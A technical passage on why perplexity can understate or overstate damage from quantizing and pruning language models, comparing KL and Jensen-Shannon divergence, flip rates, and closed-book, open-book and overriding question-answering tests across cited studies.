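When f is small, even much worse damage adds little to perplexity. If the fifty probabilities fell to one in a million, perplexity would still rise by only 7%. Perplexity would also rise by 2.2% if every token in the text lost 0.022 nats of log-probability, which lowers a probability of 0.80 to 0.78. Perplexity alone can't distinguish this small loss on every token from damage concentrated in fifty tokens.

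Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found a pattern that dilution would explain. They rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits and asked the models trivia questions with no supporting text. At the settings that kept perplexity lowest, perplexity rose by 6–16% and accuracy fell by 10–23%. These percentages measure different things, so the larger fall in accuracy proves little. Stronger evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where they replaced the rounding error of one setting with random noise of the same size. Perplexity was the same, but the model lost 3.1 times as much accuracy on one set of trivia questions.

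The lost facts were mostly obscure. The quantized models were six to eight times as likely to forget a fact that none of the other three models knew as one that all three knew. Obscure facts take up few tokens in ordinary text, so dilution is a likely reason their loss raises perplexity so little, though Sathyanarayanan and Xu did not trace the loss token by token. Perplexity did rank the settings within each model well. In 33 of 34 pairs, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for definitions of rare words. The rank correlation between perplexity and damage was 0.96, but damage differed twelvefold between models with similar rises in perplexity.

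*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance* (Khanal and Capone, 2024) reports a larger gap. Khanal and Capone pruned half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B with SparseGPT and tested it on 5,000 written instructions with reference answers. Perplexity on these samples rose by 1.42%, from 2.669 to 2.706, while the number of responses that matched the reference exactly fell by 65%, from 121 to 42. The 65% drop involves few responses because the intact model matched the reference in only 2.4% of cases. A more lenient score, which gives credit for overlapping words, fell by 34%. Dilution may account for part of the gap, but so may the difference between predicting the next token of a reference answer and writing a whole answer unaided.

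### Cancellation

Gains on other tokens can completely hide a loss of knowledge. In the example above, the fifty forgotten facts add 219 nats to the total loss. If the same intervention lowers the loss on each of the other 9,950 tokens by 0.022 nats, perplexity stays at 7.39. A gain of this size raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51. An intervention could produce it by making the model's predictions fit the test text slightly better. Larger gains do occur. When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits, its perplexity improved by 5.6%.

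Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares models from the Llama-2 and Yi families with quantized copies, question by question. It counts an answer as a flip if it breaks (goes from right to wrong) or heals (goes from wrong to right), but not if it changes from one wrong answer to another. If B is the share of answers that break and H the share that heal, accuracy changes by H − B, while the flip rate is B + H. The table shows four of the paper's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. B and H are calculated from the accuracy change and the flip rate.

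| Model and method | Accuracy before | Change (points) | Flips | Broke | Healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B chat, 8-bit | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-13B chat, GPTQ 4-bit | 53.54% | −0.14 | 6.49% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-70B chat, 4-bit | 63.17% | −0.78 | 5.65% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-2-7B chat, SmoothQuant 8-bit | 47.21% | −2.36 | 13.62% | 8.0% | 5.6% |

About as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This may seem surprising, because a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to any of three others, and only one of them is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. The 70-billion-parameter model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more easily. The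 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, rather than the third expected by chance, presumably because the right option was often the second most probable.

A change in accuracy often understates how many answers changed between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. The changes don't always balance, though. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's trivia tests, where the model had to produce the answer itself, each quantized model went from right to wrong on three to seventeen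 times as many questions as it went from wrong to right.

It is harder to say whether balanced flips amount to damage. Many of the affected answers were close calls, and a model loses nothing by replacing one lucky guess with another. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are a warning of damage that shows up in longer answers. GPT-4 gave scores out of ten to the models' replies to eighty two-part questions, and Llama-2-70B chat fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits. But GPT-4 also gave one quantized copy of the 13-billion-parameter model 6.86, against 6.52 for the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size can also account for much of the 70B model's drop. Dutta and colleagues also read the largest model's replies and found many in which the quantized copies ignored instructions or made mistakes that the original did not, though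 they admit that this reading was subjective.

### Whether random noise leaves perplexity unchanged

Dutta and colleagues plotted how much quantization changed the log-probability of each WikiText token and found the changes roughly symmetric around zero, as if quantization had added random noise. They argue that adding any amount of symmetric noise to a model's log-probabilities would leave perplexity unchanged. When they demonstrated this on Llama-2-13B chat, perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but at the highest level the model ranked the correct token first only 21.5% of the time, down from 61.3%.

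The claim fails once the probabilities are made to sum to one again, as they must. Write p_v for the intact model's probability of token v, and add noise ε_v with a mean of zero to its logarithm. The softmax function then divides every result by their sum:

q_v = p_v · exp(ε_v) / Z, where Z = Σ_v p_v · exp(ε_v)

The log loss on the correct token y becomes −ln p_y − ε_y + ln Z. Over many tokens, the ε_y terms average out to zero, but the average of ln Z is above zero because the logarithm curves downwards. The noise therefore raises perplexity unless it shifts all tokens equally.

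When the correct token is already likely, equal and opposite disturbances to the log-probabilities don't cancel in the average loss, because the token has little room to gain. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.80. Adding 1 to its log-probability and subtracting 1 from the other's raises that probability to 0.967 after normalization, which lowers the loss by 0.19 nats. The opposite disturbance reduces the probability to 0.351, which raises the loss by 0.82 nats.

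The same reasoning makes it possible to check the published figures. Dutta and colleagues also report the KL divergence between the intact and the noisy model, which at each position is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p_v · ln(p_v / q_v)

Substituting q_v gives ln Z − Σ_v p_v · ε_v, which has the same average as ln Z. With noise of this kind, the expected rise in log loss equals the expected KL divergence. The last column below applies that rule to their figures, assuming both measures come from the same text.

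| Standard deviation of the noise | Reported KL (nats) | Reported perplexity | Perplexity implied by the KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.70 | 6.96 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 5.70 | 36.6 |
| 5 | 5.67 | 5.70 | about 1,650 |

The constant 5.70 probably came from adding noise to the correct tokens' log-probabilities without dividing by Z. The losses and gains from a real intervention may still offset each other, and the symmetric plots suggest that much of this happens in quantized models. But purely random noise raises the loss by an amount that grows with the square of the noise's size while the noise is small.

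### Confidence

Log loss combines two things that people usually want to keep apart: how often a model is right, and how sure it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, separate them with a simple model of yes-or-no questions. The predictor is right in a share a of cases and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. When it is right, the correct answer has a probability of c. When it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of 1 − c. The mean log loss is therefore

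L = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

Compare a predictor with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.80 with another that has accuracy 0.85 and confidence 0.99:

- L(0.80, 0.80) = 0.80 × 0.223 + 0.20 × 1.609 = 0.500, a perplexity of 1.65
- L(0.85, 0.99) = 0.85 × 0.010 + 0.15 × 4.605 = 0.699, a perplexity of 2.01

The more accurate predictor has the worse perplexity, because each of its mistakes costs 4.6 nats. To find how accurate it would have to be to draw level, set the loss at the new confidence c′ equal to the old loss L and solve for the new accuracy a′:

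a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

This iso-perplexity relation gives an accuracy of 0.893 when L = 0.500 and c′ = 0.99. A predictor with 99% confidence and an accuracy between 80% and 89% is right more often than the original but has a higher perplexity.

A less accurate predictor can also have lower perplexity. A predictor with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.60 has a loss of 0.592. If its confidence rises to 0.70, its accuracy can fall to 0.722 before perplexity rises above its original value. For a fixed accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so perplexity improves as confidence moves towards that point and worsens as it moves away, even if every answer stays the same.

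Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem about copying strings of zeros and ones. It covers transformers that predict each token from the ones before it and use "compact" position embeddings, a condition that most current designs meet. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token and that no probability falls below some fixed floor. It also assumes that there is an infinite bitstring whose every prefix the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. Then, for any small margin δ, at every length beyond some threshold there is another bitstring that the model copies wrongly, even though its mean log loss on that string is below −ln(1 − γ) + δ. If γ is zero, meaning the model gives each correct bit of the infinite string's prefixes a probability of 1, the loss on the miscopied strings approaches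 zero as they get longer.

The proof rests on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues, who showed that such a transformer gives nearly the same output probabilities for two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places. If one bit changes in a very long string that the model copies confidently, the model will therefore output the original string and get that bit wrong. If the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives the changed bit a probability of one in a million and each of the others 0.999, the mean loss is 0.015 nats and the perplexity is 1.015. This is an extreme case of dilution, because one wrong bit makes the whole copy a failure.

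Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer trained only to copy bitstrings and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. Each model had to copy a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the rows got longer, the output probabilities for the two became more alike, the probability of the final 1 collapsed, and the two log losses converged. Gemma's curves were noisy because the model sometimes predicted the end of the answer too early, and the researchers drew trend lines through them. The results are consistent with the theorem, but they cover only two models and one pair of patterns.

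To look for the effect of confidence during training, they trained another small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, perplexity tracked the score closely, with a correlation of −0.94 between log loss and score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The copy with the best score was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

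These results concern model selection, the choice between separately trained models or between stages of training. The formula also applies to interventions, since it holds for any two sets of predictions, but it matters only if the intervention changes the model's confidence. The theorem is less useful for interventions because it doesn't establish whether pruning or ablation adds failures. It establishes that a confident model already fails on some inputs with little effect on perplexity, as does an altered model that meets the same conditions.

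Quantization changes a model's confidence. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) studied this in *TempQuant* using temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing the order of the tokens. They found that Qwen3-4B rounded to 3 bits spread its probabilities as widely at a temperature of 0.6 as the original did at 0.74. Since perplexity penalizes both too much and too little confidence, a shift like this could raise or lower perplexity, depending on how well the original's confidence matched its accuracy.

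### Exaggeration

Perplexity can also make an intervention look worse than it is. If every correct token loses 0.2 nats, its probability falls to 82% of what it was, and perplexity rises by exp(0.2) − 1, or 22%. In the table of financial results, a rise of that size would fall between round-to-nearest and SparseGPT, well into the range where the models lost abilities. Yet the top-ranked token may stay the same in every position, in which case a model that always outputs the top-ranked token would write the same text as before. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and that the first is correct. After losing 0.2 nats, it has a probability of 0.49. If the other two share the rest in the same proportion as before, they have 0.32 and 0.19, so the correct token still comes first.

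The fifty fact-bearing tokens in the dilution example could raise perplexity by 22% only if the log-probability of each fell by 40 nats, which would reduce its probability from 0.80 to about 3 in a billion billion. A loss spread evenly across tokens that changes no answers can therefore raise perplexity more than the destruction of every fact.

A few unimportant tokens can also have a large effect on perplexity, because log loss has no upper limit. If an intervention lowered the probability of fifty line breaks in the 10,000 tokens from nearly 1 to one in a billion, each would add 20.7 nats to the total loss, and perplexity would rise by 11%. The model would be bad at predicting the layout of the text, which may not matter to anyone. Something similar may have happened when OLMo-7B lost its super weight. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it kept most of its accuracy on science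 questions.

An even loss of confidence can still do harm. Many programs choose the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the example with three tokens, the chance of picking an incorrect token rises from 40% to 51%, and such picks accumulate over a long answer. Athmaram and colleagues found that the quantized Qwen3-4B kept the same most likely token at most positions and only spread its probabilities more evenly. The most likely token changed at a small share of positions, but these accounted for most of the KL divergence from the original.

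They also found that some of the damage to the model's answers depended on the sampling temperature. At the recommended 0.6, the 3-bit model solved 30% of a set of mathematics problems, against 96% for the original, mainly because it fell into endless repetition. Raising the temperature to about 1.0 and removing a filter on unlikely tokens increased this to 52%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the 3-bit model must still have had some of the ability it seemed to have lost.

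### Distance from the intact model

One remedy is to use KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities of the altered model with those of the intact one, regardless of which token is correct. At each position it is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so a change at one position cannot cancel a change at another.

KL divergence is the expected increase in log loss on text sampled from the intact model. If the intact model gives token v probability p_v at some position and the altered model gives it q_v, the altered model's loss on that token is higher by ln(p_v / q_v). Token v appears in the sampled text with probability p_v, so the expected increase at that position is Σ_v p_v · ln(p_v / q_v), which is the KL divergence. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) gives the version for whole texts, which averages over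 texts drawn from the reference model and breaks down into one such term for each next token.

In the last example, the altered model's loss is 0.20 nats higher when the first of the three tokens comes next and 0.24 nats lower when either of the others does. In text sampled from the intact model, the first token comes next 60% of the time, so the expected increase in loss, which equals the KL divergence, is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.024 nats.

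Human text need not follow the intact model's probabilities. If people in fact continue with the first token only half the time, the expected change is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.24, or −0.02 nats. The altered model predicts the text better, because the intact model was too sure of its favourite. In general, if r stands for the frequencies in human text,

expected change in loss = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p)

Perplexity falls whenever the altered model predicts human text better, on average, than the intact model does. A fall in perplexity after an intervention therefore does not prove that the model is unharmed, or even that it has changed little.

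KL divergence often separates methods that perplexity barely distinguishes. In *ApexQuant* (2026), several ways of storing weights in 4 bits differed by 8% in perplexity but by a factor of 3.5 in KL divergence. A low KL divergence can also be reassuring. According to *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), six disturbed models all kept their original accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

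KL divergence is still averaged over tokens, so damage to a few of them is still diluted. If the probability of each of the fifty fact-bearing tokens falls from 0.80 to 0.01 and the alternatives keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence at each is 3.2 nats, but the mean over 10,000 tokens is only 0.016. That mean would be noticeable if nothing else in the model had changed, but not after quantization, which slightly changes nearly every prediction.

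*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* shows how much the relation between KL divergence and changed predictions depends on the text. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the rate at which the top-ranked token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the factor between them varied fourfold across combinations of model and text. On mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for the divergence, a given KL meant fewer changed tokens than on ordinary text. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked the rate of changed tokens more consistently. A mean of 0.05 usually meant that about 5% of top-ranked tokens had changed. When two copies came from different models and texts, KL ranked them incorrectly by rate of changed tokens in 10.8% of cases, and total variation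 did so in 1.3%. When methods were tested on the same model and text, KL almost always ranked them correctly.

Khanal and Capone prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence gives the same result whichever model comes first, and it can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats). KL divergence grows without limit as the altered model's probability for a token approaches zero, if the intact model considered that token likely. In Khanal and Capone's tests, JS divergence rose steadily as they pruned more weights, while perplexity stayed flat until about half were gone. GPT-4's ratings of the models' answers fell over the same range, which Khanal and Capone take as support for JS divergence. The support is weak, since any quantity that grows with sparsity would have risen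 as the ratings fell.

The direction of the comparison matters too. KL(p‖q) is large when the altered model gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the intact model, and KL(q‖p) is large when it gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the intact model. Athmaram and colleagues trained small add-ons that adjusted the temperature of the 3-bit Qwen3-4B at every token to bring it closer to the original. At a requested temperature of 0.3, the add-on that minimized KL(p‖q) raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 10% to 40%. The add-on for JS divergence raised it to 23%, while the one for KL(q‖p) lowered it to 8%. On short summaries, though, the add-on for KL(q‖p) kept the output closest to the original's.

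Software errors can also distort measurements of very small changes. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard software function for KL divergence is least accurate for the quantized models closest to the original. The function's result was off by more than 600% at two common levels of precision when it was used to compare two ways of running the same unaltered model.

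### Why divergence doesn't identify the lost ability

A divergence measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth or away from it. It also combines changes in punctuation, style, facts and arithmetic into one number. Khanal and Capone encountered this problem with their own measure, JS divergence. When they calibrated SparseGPT with instructions instead of web text, the pruned model matched the reference answers more often than the intact one, in 3.2% of cases against 2.4%. The JS divergence was still 0.079, which does not show that the change was an improvement.

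Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, put the point into a formula. On a test of N questions,

score(altered) = score(intact) + (gained − lost) / N

where "gained" counts the questions that only the altered model gets right and "lost" those that only the intact model does. They computed both for 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. KL divergence tracked the sum of gained and lost questions but not reliably the difference. Among the Qwen versions closest to the original, its rank correlation with the sum was 0.94 and with the average score 0.00. For Devstral the figures were 0.55 and −0.24, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. Perplexity did no better.

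Both measures worked among badly damaged versions, where KL's correlation with the score was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. The failure near the original is partly expected, because those versions had nearly equal scores and noise in the tests could easily have scrambled their order. There were also only 17 such versions for Qwen and 16 for Devstral. The result shows that KL is a poor guide for choosing among nearly intact models, but it doesn't establish that KL misses real differences between them.

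*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* describes two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on a set of mathematics problems, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of top-ranked tokens. Yet accuracy fell by 33.3 points in the copy pruned by magnitude and rose by 4.8 points in the copy pruned with Wanda.

### Loss on chosen tokens

The other remedy is to keep the log loss but average it only over tokens whose prediction depends on the ability being tested. On the fifty fact-bearing tokens alone, the mean loss rises from 0.22 to 4.61 nats and perplexity from 1.25 to 100. Unrelated tokens no longer dilute the increase, so it indicates damage to that ability. LongPPL, which Veličković and colleagues mention as a possible replacement for ordinary perplexity, also averages over fewer tokens.

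Restricting the loss to chosen tokens means the test needs labels again, and the tokens can be poorly chosen. A year may be easy to guess because it appeared two sentences earlier in the same text, in which case a low loss doesn't show that the model has retained the fact. With only fifty tokens, a few unusual ones can dominate the average. The restricted loss also still rises when the model only becomes less confident. If the probability of every chosen token falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the restricted perplexity rises by 23%, even if the model still ranks every correct token first.

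Leaving out obviously irrelevant tokens is not enough either. Nikolić and colleagues measured KL only on the tokens of the model's responses, and only over the 20 or 60 most likely candidates at each position. Among the nearly intact versions, KL's correlation with the average score was still close to zero for Qwen and weak for Devstral. Only a few tokens in a response determine whether it is correct, and any fluent model would predict many of the others.

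## Tests that separate facts in the weights from facts in the prompt

Even on well-chosen tokens, log loss mixes confidence with correctness, so researchers also ask the model questions and count the right answers. They vary what the prompt contains to find out whether an intervention has damaged the model's recall of stored facts or its use of the prompt. They may supply no supporting text, a passage with the true answer, or a passage with a false one. They may also set a problem whose solution the model can't have learned in training.

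### One question in three formats

*DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Which country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", which works in all three question formats.

| Test | Passage in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Ukraine |
| Open-book | A sentence listing the seven neighbours of Ukraine, including Belarus and Romania | Ukraine |
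| Overriding | The same sentence with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil |

The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which measured how much a model had stored in its weights by asking it questions without a passage to copy the answers from. A wrong answer on such a test doesn't prove that the weights have lost the fact.

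In the open-book test, a model that answers "Ukraine" may have drawn on the passage or on its weights. The overriding test removes this ambiguity. A model that answers "Brazil" must have used the passage, since nothing in its training would lead it to that answer. "Ukraine" suggests that the model used the stored fact, and a third country suggests that neither source worked properly.

Neeman and colleagues tested versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the same 1,365 questions in each format. A version trained to answer without passages got 27.7% right. A version trained on ordinary passages got 79.3% right when the passage was true and 66.8% when it was altered. Even an undamaged model can therefore score noticeably lower on the overriding test than on the open-book one.

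The method for altering passages comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software selects questions whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number. It then replaces that answer throughout the passage, usually with an answer of the same type from another question. In one example, the altered passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in 1917.

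Passages with a replaced answer can be awkward. When people read a sample of them, they found the replacement grammatical in 84% of cases and picked out the intended answer in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for unaltered passages. Some of the difficulty of an overriding test is therefore unrelated to memory. The plausibility of the replacement also matters. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, their model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. A person might well do the same, so a low overriding score doesn't always mean poor reading.

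### The datasets and what counts as correct

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, used all three formats to find out what pruning does to language models. Their study, which first appeared in 2023, set the pattern for later comparisons of recall with use of the prompt. They drew on four datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Format | Questions used |
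|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | Closed-book | 7,993 |
| TriviaQA, filtered | Those whose passages fit into the prompt | Open-book | 881 |
| WebQuestions | Pairs of questions and answers based on the Freebase database | Closed-book | 2,032 |
| NaturalQuestions | Google searches | Open-book | 7,700 |
| DisentQA | NaturalQuestions with altered passages | Overriding | 7,700 |

The passages vary in quality. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took questions and answers from 14 quiz and trivia websites and used software to collect web pages and Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. An article can contain the right words without answering the question, and a human annotator found that the Wikipedia articles supported an answer for only about 80% of a sample. The team also found that 17% of the examples they analysed required outside knowledge. One question asks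 for the female member of the duo Eurythmics, and the passage names Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart without saying which of them is a woman. So even the open-book version of TriviaQA partly tests facts in the weights.

For NaturalQuestions, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked the paragraph that answered the query and, where possible, a short answer within it (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki et al., 2019). Because people chose the passages, the dataset is a cleaner test of reading.

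Jin and colleagues scored every answer by exact match, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to an accepted one. In TriviaQA, the accepted answers include the alternative names that Wikipedia records for the same person or thing, while in DisentQA the replacement is the expected answer. Neeman and colleagues looked at 73 questions that one of their models got wrong and a simpler one got right, and found that 14 of the "wrong" answers were correct but worded differently, such as "Napoleon" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". An intervention that changes only how a model words its answers could therefore appear to cause a loss of facts.

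To reduce this risk, each prompt began with a solved example that showed the expected form of the answer. The passage followed, if there was one, and then the question. The model wrote its answer by choosing the most likely token at each step.

### Functions drawn at random

In the fourth kind of test, the model has no stored answer to recall. The prompt lists inputs and outputs of a randomly chosen function, and the model has to give the output for a new input. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights.

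One of the prompts used by Jin and colleagues contains 32 lines such as "[5, -5, -1, 6] = -1" and "[3, 5, -9, -2] = 1", and ends with "[-3, 9, 0, -5] =". Each list of four whole numbers between −10 and 10 is a point in four-dimensional space. A randomly chosen flat boundary divides the space in two, and the label depends on which side the point falls:

f(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ > c, and −1 otherwise

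The prompt doesn't include the weights w or the cutoff c, but its examples contain a pattern. The third and fourth numbers are both negative in all sixteen examples labeled 1 and in only two of the sixteen labeled −1.

The study also used small random neural networks, which assign one of two labels, and random decision trees, which assign one of four. Each tree checks whether one number in the list is negative, then checks another, and assigns a label based on the results. The researchers drew 2,048 different examples of each of the three kinds of function. Passkey tests, in which the model must retrieve a random number hidden in a long text, also rule out recall from the weights, but they require only copying. In a function test, the model must work out a rule and apply it to a new input.

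### How much pruning each ability survived

Jin and colleagues pruned OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B with SparseGPT, without any retraining. They removed weights only from the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks, which hold more than 97.5% of each model's parameters. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which the average accuracy of the four models stayed within 5% of its original value:

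average accuracy after pruning ≥ 0.95 × average accuracy before pruning

If the intact models average 40%, the pruned ones must average at least 38%. The results were as follows:

| Test | Dataset or function | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA, filtered | 50% |
| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
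| Overriding | DisentQA | 70% |
| Function | Flat boundary | 60% |
| Function | Neural network | 60% |
| Function | Decision tree | 70% |

The models could lose about twice as many weights before they got worse at using the prompt as they could before they got worse at recall. This result holds only for the average across models. Suppose two models score 50% and two score 20%, for an average of 35%. If one of the weaker models falls to 14%, it loses nearly a third of its correct answers, but the average falls only to 33.5%, which is within the limit. A gain in one model can also hide a loss in another. Pruning raised OPT-30B's accuracy on DisentQA by 9.7%, which may have helped the overriding test reach 70%.

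### The same pruning measured by perplexity

Jin and colleagues also measured perplexity, on a sample of general web text. The table shows their figures for two of the models alongside the tests that the four models still passed on average. The percentage rises are calculated from their figures.

| Sparsity | LLaMA-13B | OPT-30B | Tests within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 | 10.9 | All |
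| 30% | 6.8 (+3%) | 11.0 (+1%) | All |
| 40% | 7.1 (+8%) | 11.1 (+2%) | All except closed-book TriviaQA |
| 50% | 7.8 (+18%) | 11.4 (+5%) | Open-book, overriding, functions |
| 60% | 10.0 (+52%) | 12.2 (+12%) | Open-book NaturalQuestions, overriding, functions |
| 70% | 20.0 (+203%) | 14.6 (+34%) | Overriding, decision trees |

Up to 30% sparsity, perplexity and accuracy on the tests change little. At 40%, perplexity understates the loss of recall. LLaMA-13B's perplexity has risen only to 7.1, which many researchers would accept, but the models have already lost more than 5% of their closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA. At 70%, perplexity overstates the loss of the ability to take an answer from a passage. LLaMA-13B's perplexity has tripled, and anyone relying on that number would discard the model, but average accuracy on the overriding test is still within 5% of its original value.

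The evidence that perplexity overstates damage is stronger than the evidence that it understates it, because crossing the 5% limit shows only that recall has fallen by more than 5%. Percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy also aren't directly comparable, so it is safer to compare two tests at the same sparsity. At 60% sparsity, perplexity is 10.0, accuracy on NaturalQuestions is nearly unchanged, and closed-book accuracy is well past its limit, so no single conversion from perplexity to damage could be right for both tests. However, each perplexity comes from a single model, while the limits are averages over four, so the table can't establish that LLaMA-13B itself kept 95% of its overriding score at a perplexity of 20.

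### Other methods, other models and separate parts

Jin and colleagues repeated three of the tests with other pruning methods and models. The first row below restates the main result. LLM-Pruner removes whole structures, and its figures are shares of the layers it was allowed to prune.

| Method and models | Closed-book TriviaQA | Open-book TriviaQA | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, two OPT and two LLaMA models | 30% | 50% | 60% |
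| Wanda, same four models | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| SparseGPT, two versions of Pythia-12B | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| LLM-Pruner, LLaMA-7B and 13B | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The order is the same in every row, but the gap between the closed-book and open-book tests varies. It shrinks from twenty points to ten with Wanda and with Pythia, and to five with LLM-Pruner. Strict scoring doesn't seem to have created the gap. When the researchers accepted a correct answer anywhere in the first 32 tokens of the two LLaMA models' output, and used a more thorough search for likely answers, the closed-book limit stayed at 30% and the open-book limit rose from 40% to 50%.

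Models that were small from the start showed a similar pattern. Closed-book accuracy was more than 5% lower for OPT-13B than for OPT-30B, but on the open-book and overriding tests even the smaller OPT-6.7B stayed within 5% of OPT-30B. All the OPT models had trained on the same number of tokens, so the amount of training can't explain this. Jin and colleagues infer that the cause is the number of parameters rather than the way pruning removes them.

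They also pruned attention and feed-forward blocks separately in LLaMA-13B. Pruning either type had about the same effect on the flat-boundary functions. On closed-book TriviaQA, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, and the researchers conclude that feed-forward layers matter more for recall. But feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, so the first removal takes out about 40% of the model and the second only about 20%. Some of the extra damage may come from removing twice as many weights. The function test can't rule this out, because performance on it holds up even when 60% of all weights are removed, so either smaller removal would hardly affect it.

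### Open-book answers that come from memory

If a model recalls some of its open-book answers from its weights, an intervention that destroys stored facts will also lower the open-book score, and the test will overstate the damage to reading. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how much stored facts help, using a family of small models called nanochat. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could search it for answers to questions in NaturalQuestions and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They called a question "supported" if the training text contained a passage that answered it.

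They then gave the models the original SQuAD passages. The best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered 72.1% of the supported questions and 61.0% of the others by exact match, although the prompt contained the answer in both cases. When another language model judged the answers more leniently, the scores were 77.9% and 73.7%, which narrowed the gap from 11 points to 4. Much of the advantage on supported questions may therefore come from wording answers the way the answer key does. Answers that appear in the training text may also be common phrases that are easier to pick out of a passage. Recall of familiar facts probably accounts for only part of the difference in open-book scores.

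A model without stored facts would be a useful control because its open-book score would reflect reading alone. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) comes close by training models on text with anonymized names. A 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 33.4% of SQuAD questions without a passage after ordinary training and 1.8% after training on anonymized text. When the models were given passages, the anonymized training also made their confidence a better guide to whether their answers were right. Training, like damage, can evidently affect a model's recall of facts differently from its ability to read a passage.

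### Unequal difficulty

Two tests can have different limits even if pruning damaged both abilities equally, because one test may be harder or include more borderline questions, so that the same disturbance changes more answers. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the limits for closed-book TriviaQA and closed-book WebQuestions differ by ten points, which is as large as the gap between closed-book WebQuestions and open-book TriviaQA. Changing the questions can therefore move the limit as far as adding a passage.

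TriviaQA offers the most direct comparison, with a limit of 30% without passages and 50% with them, but the closed-book test used all 7,993 questions and the open-book test used only the 881 with short enough passages. Asking the same questions in every format would remove this difference, but it would not make the formats equally hard, since copying a name from a paragraph may be easier than recalling it, whether or not the model is damaged.

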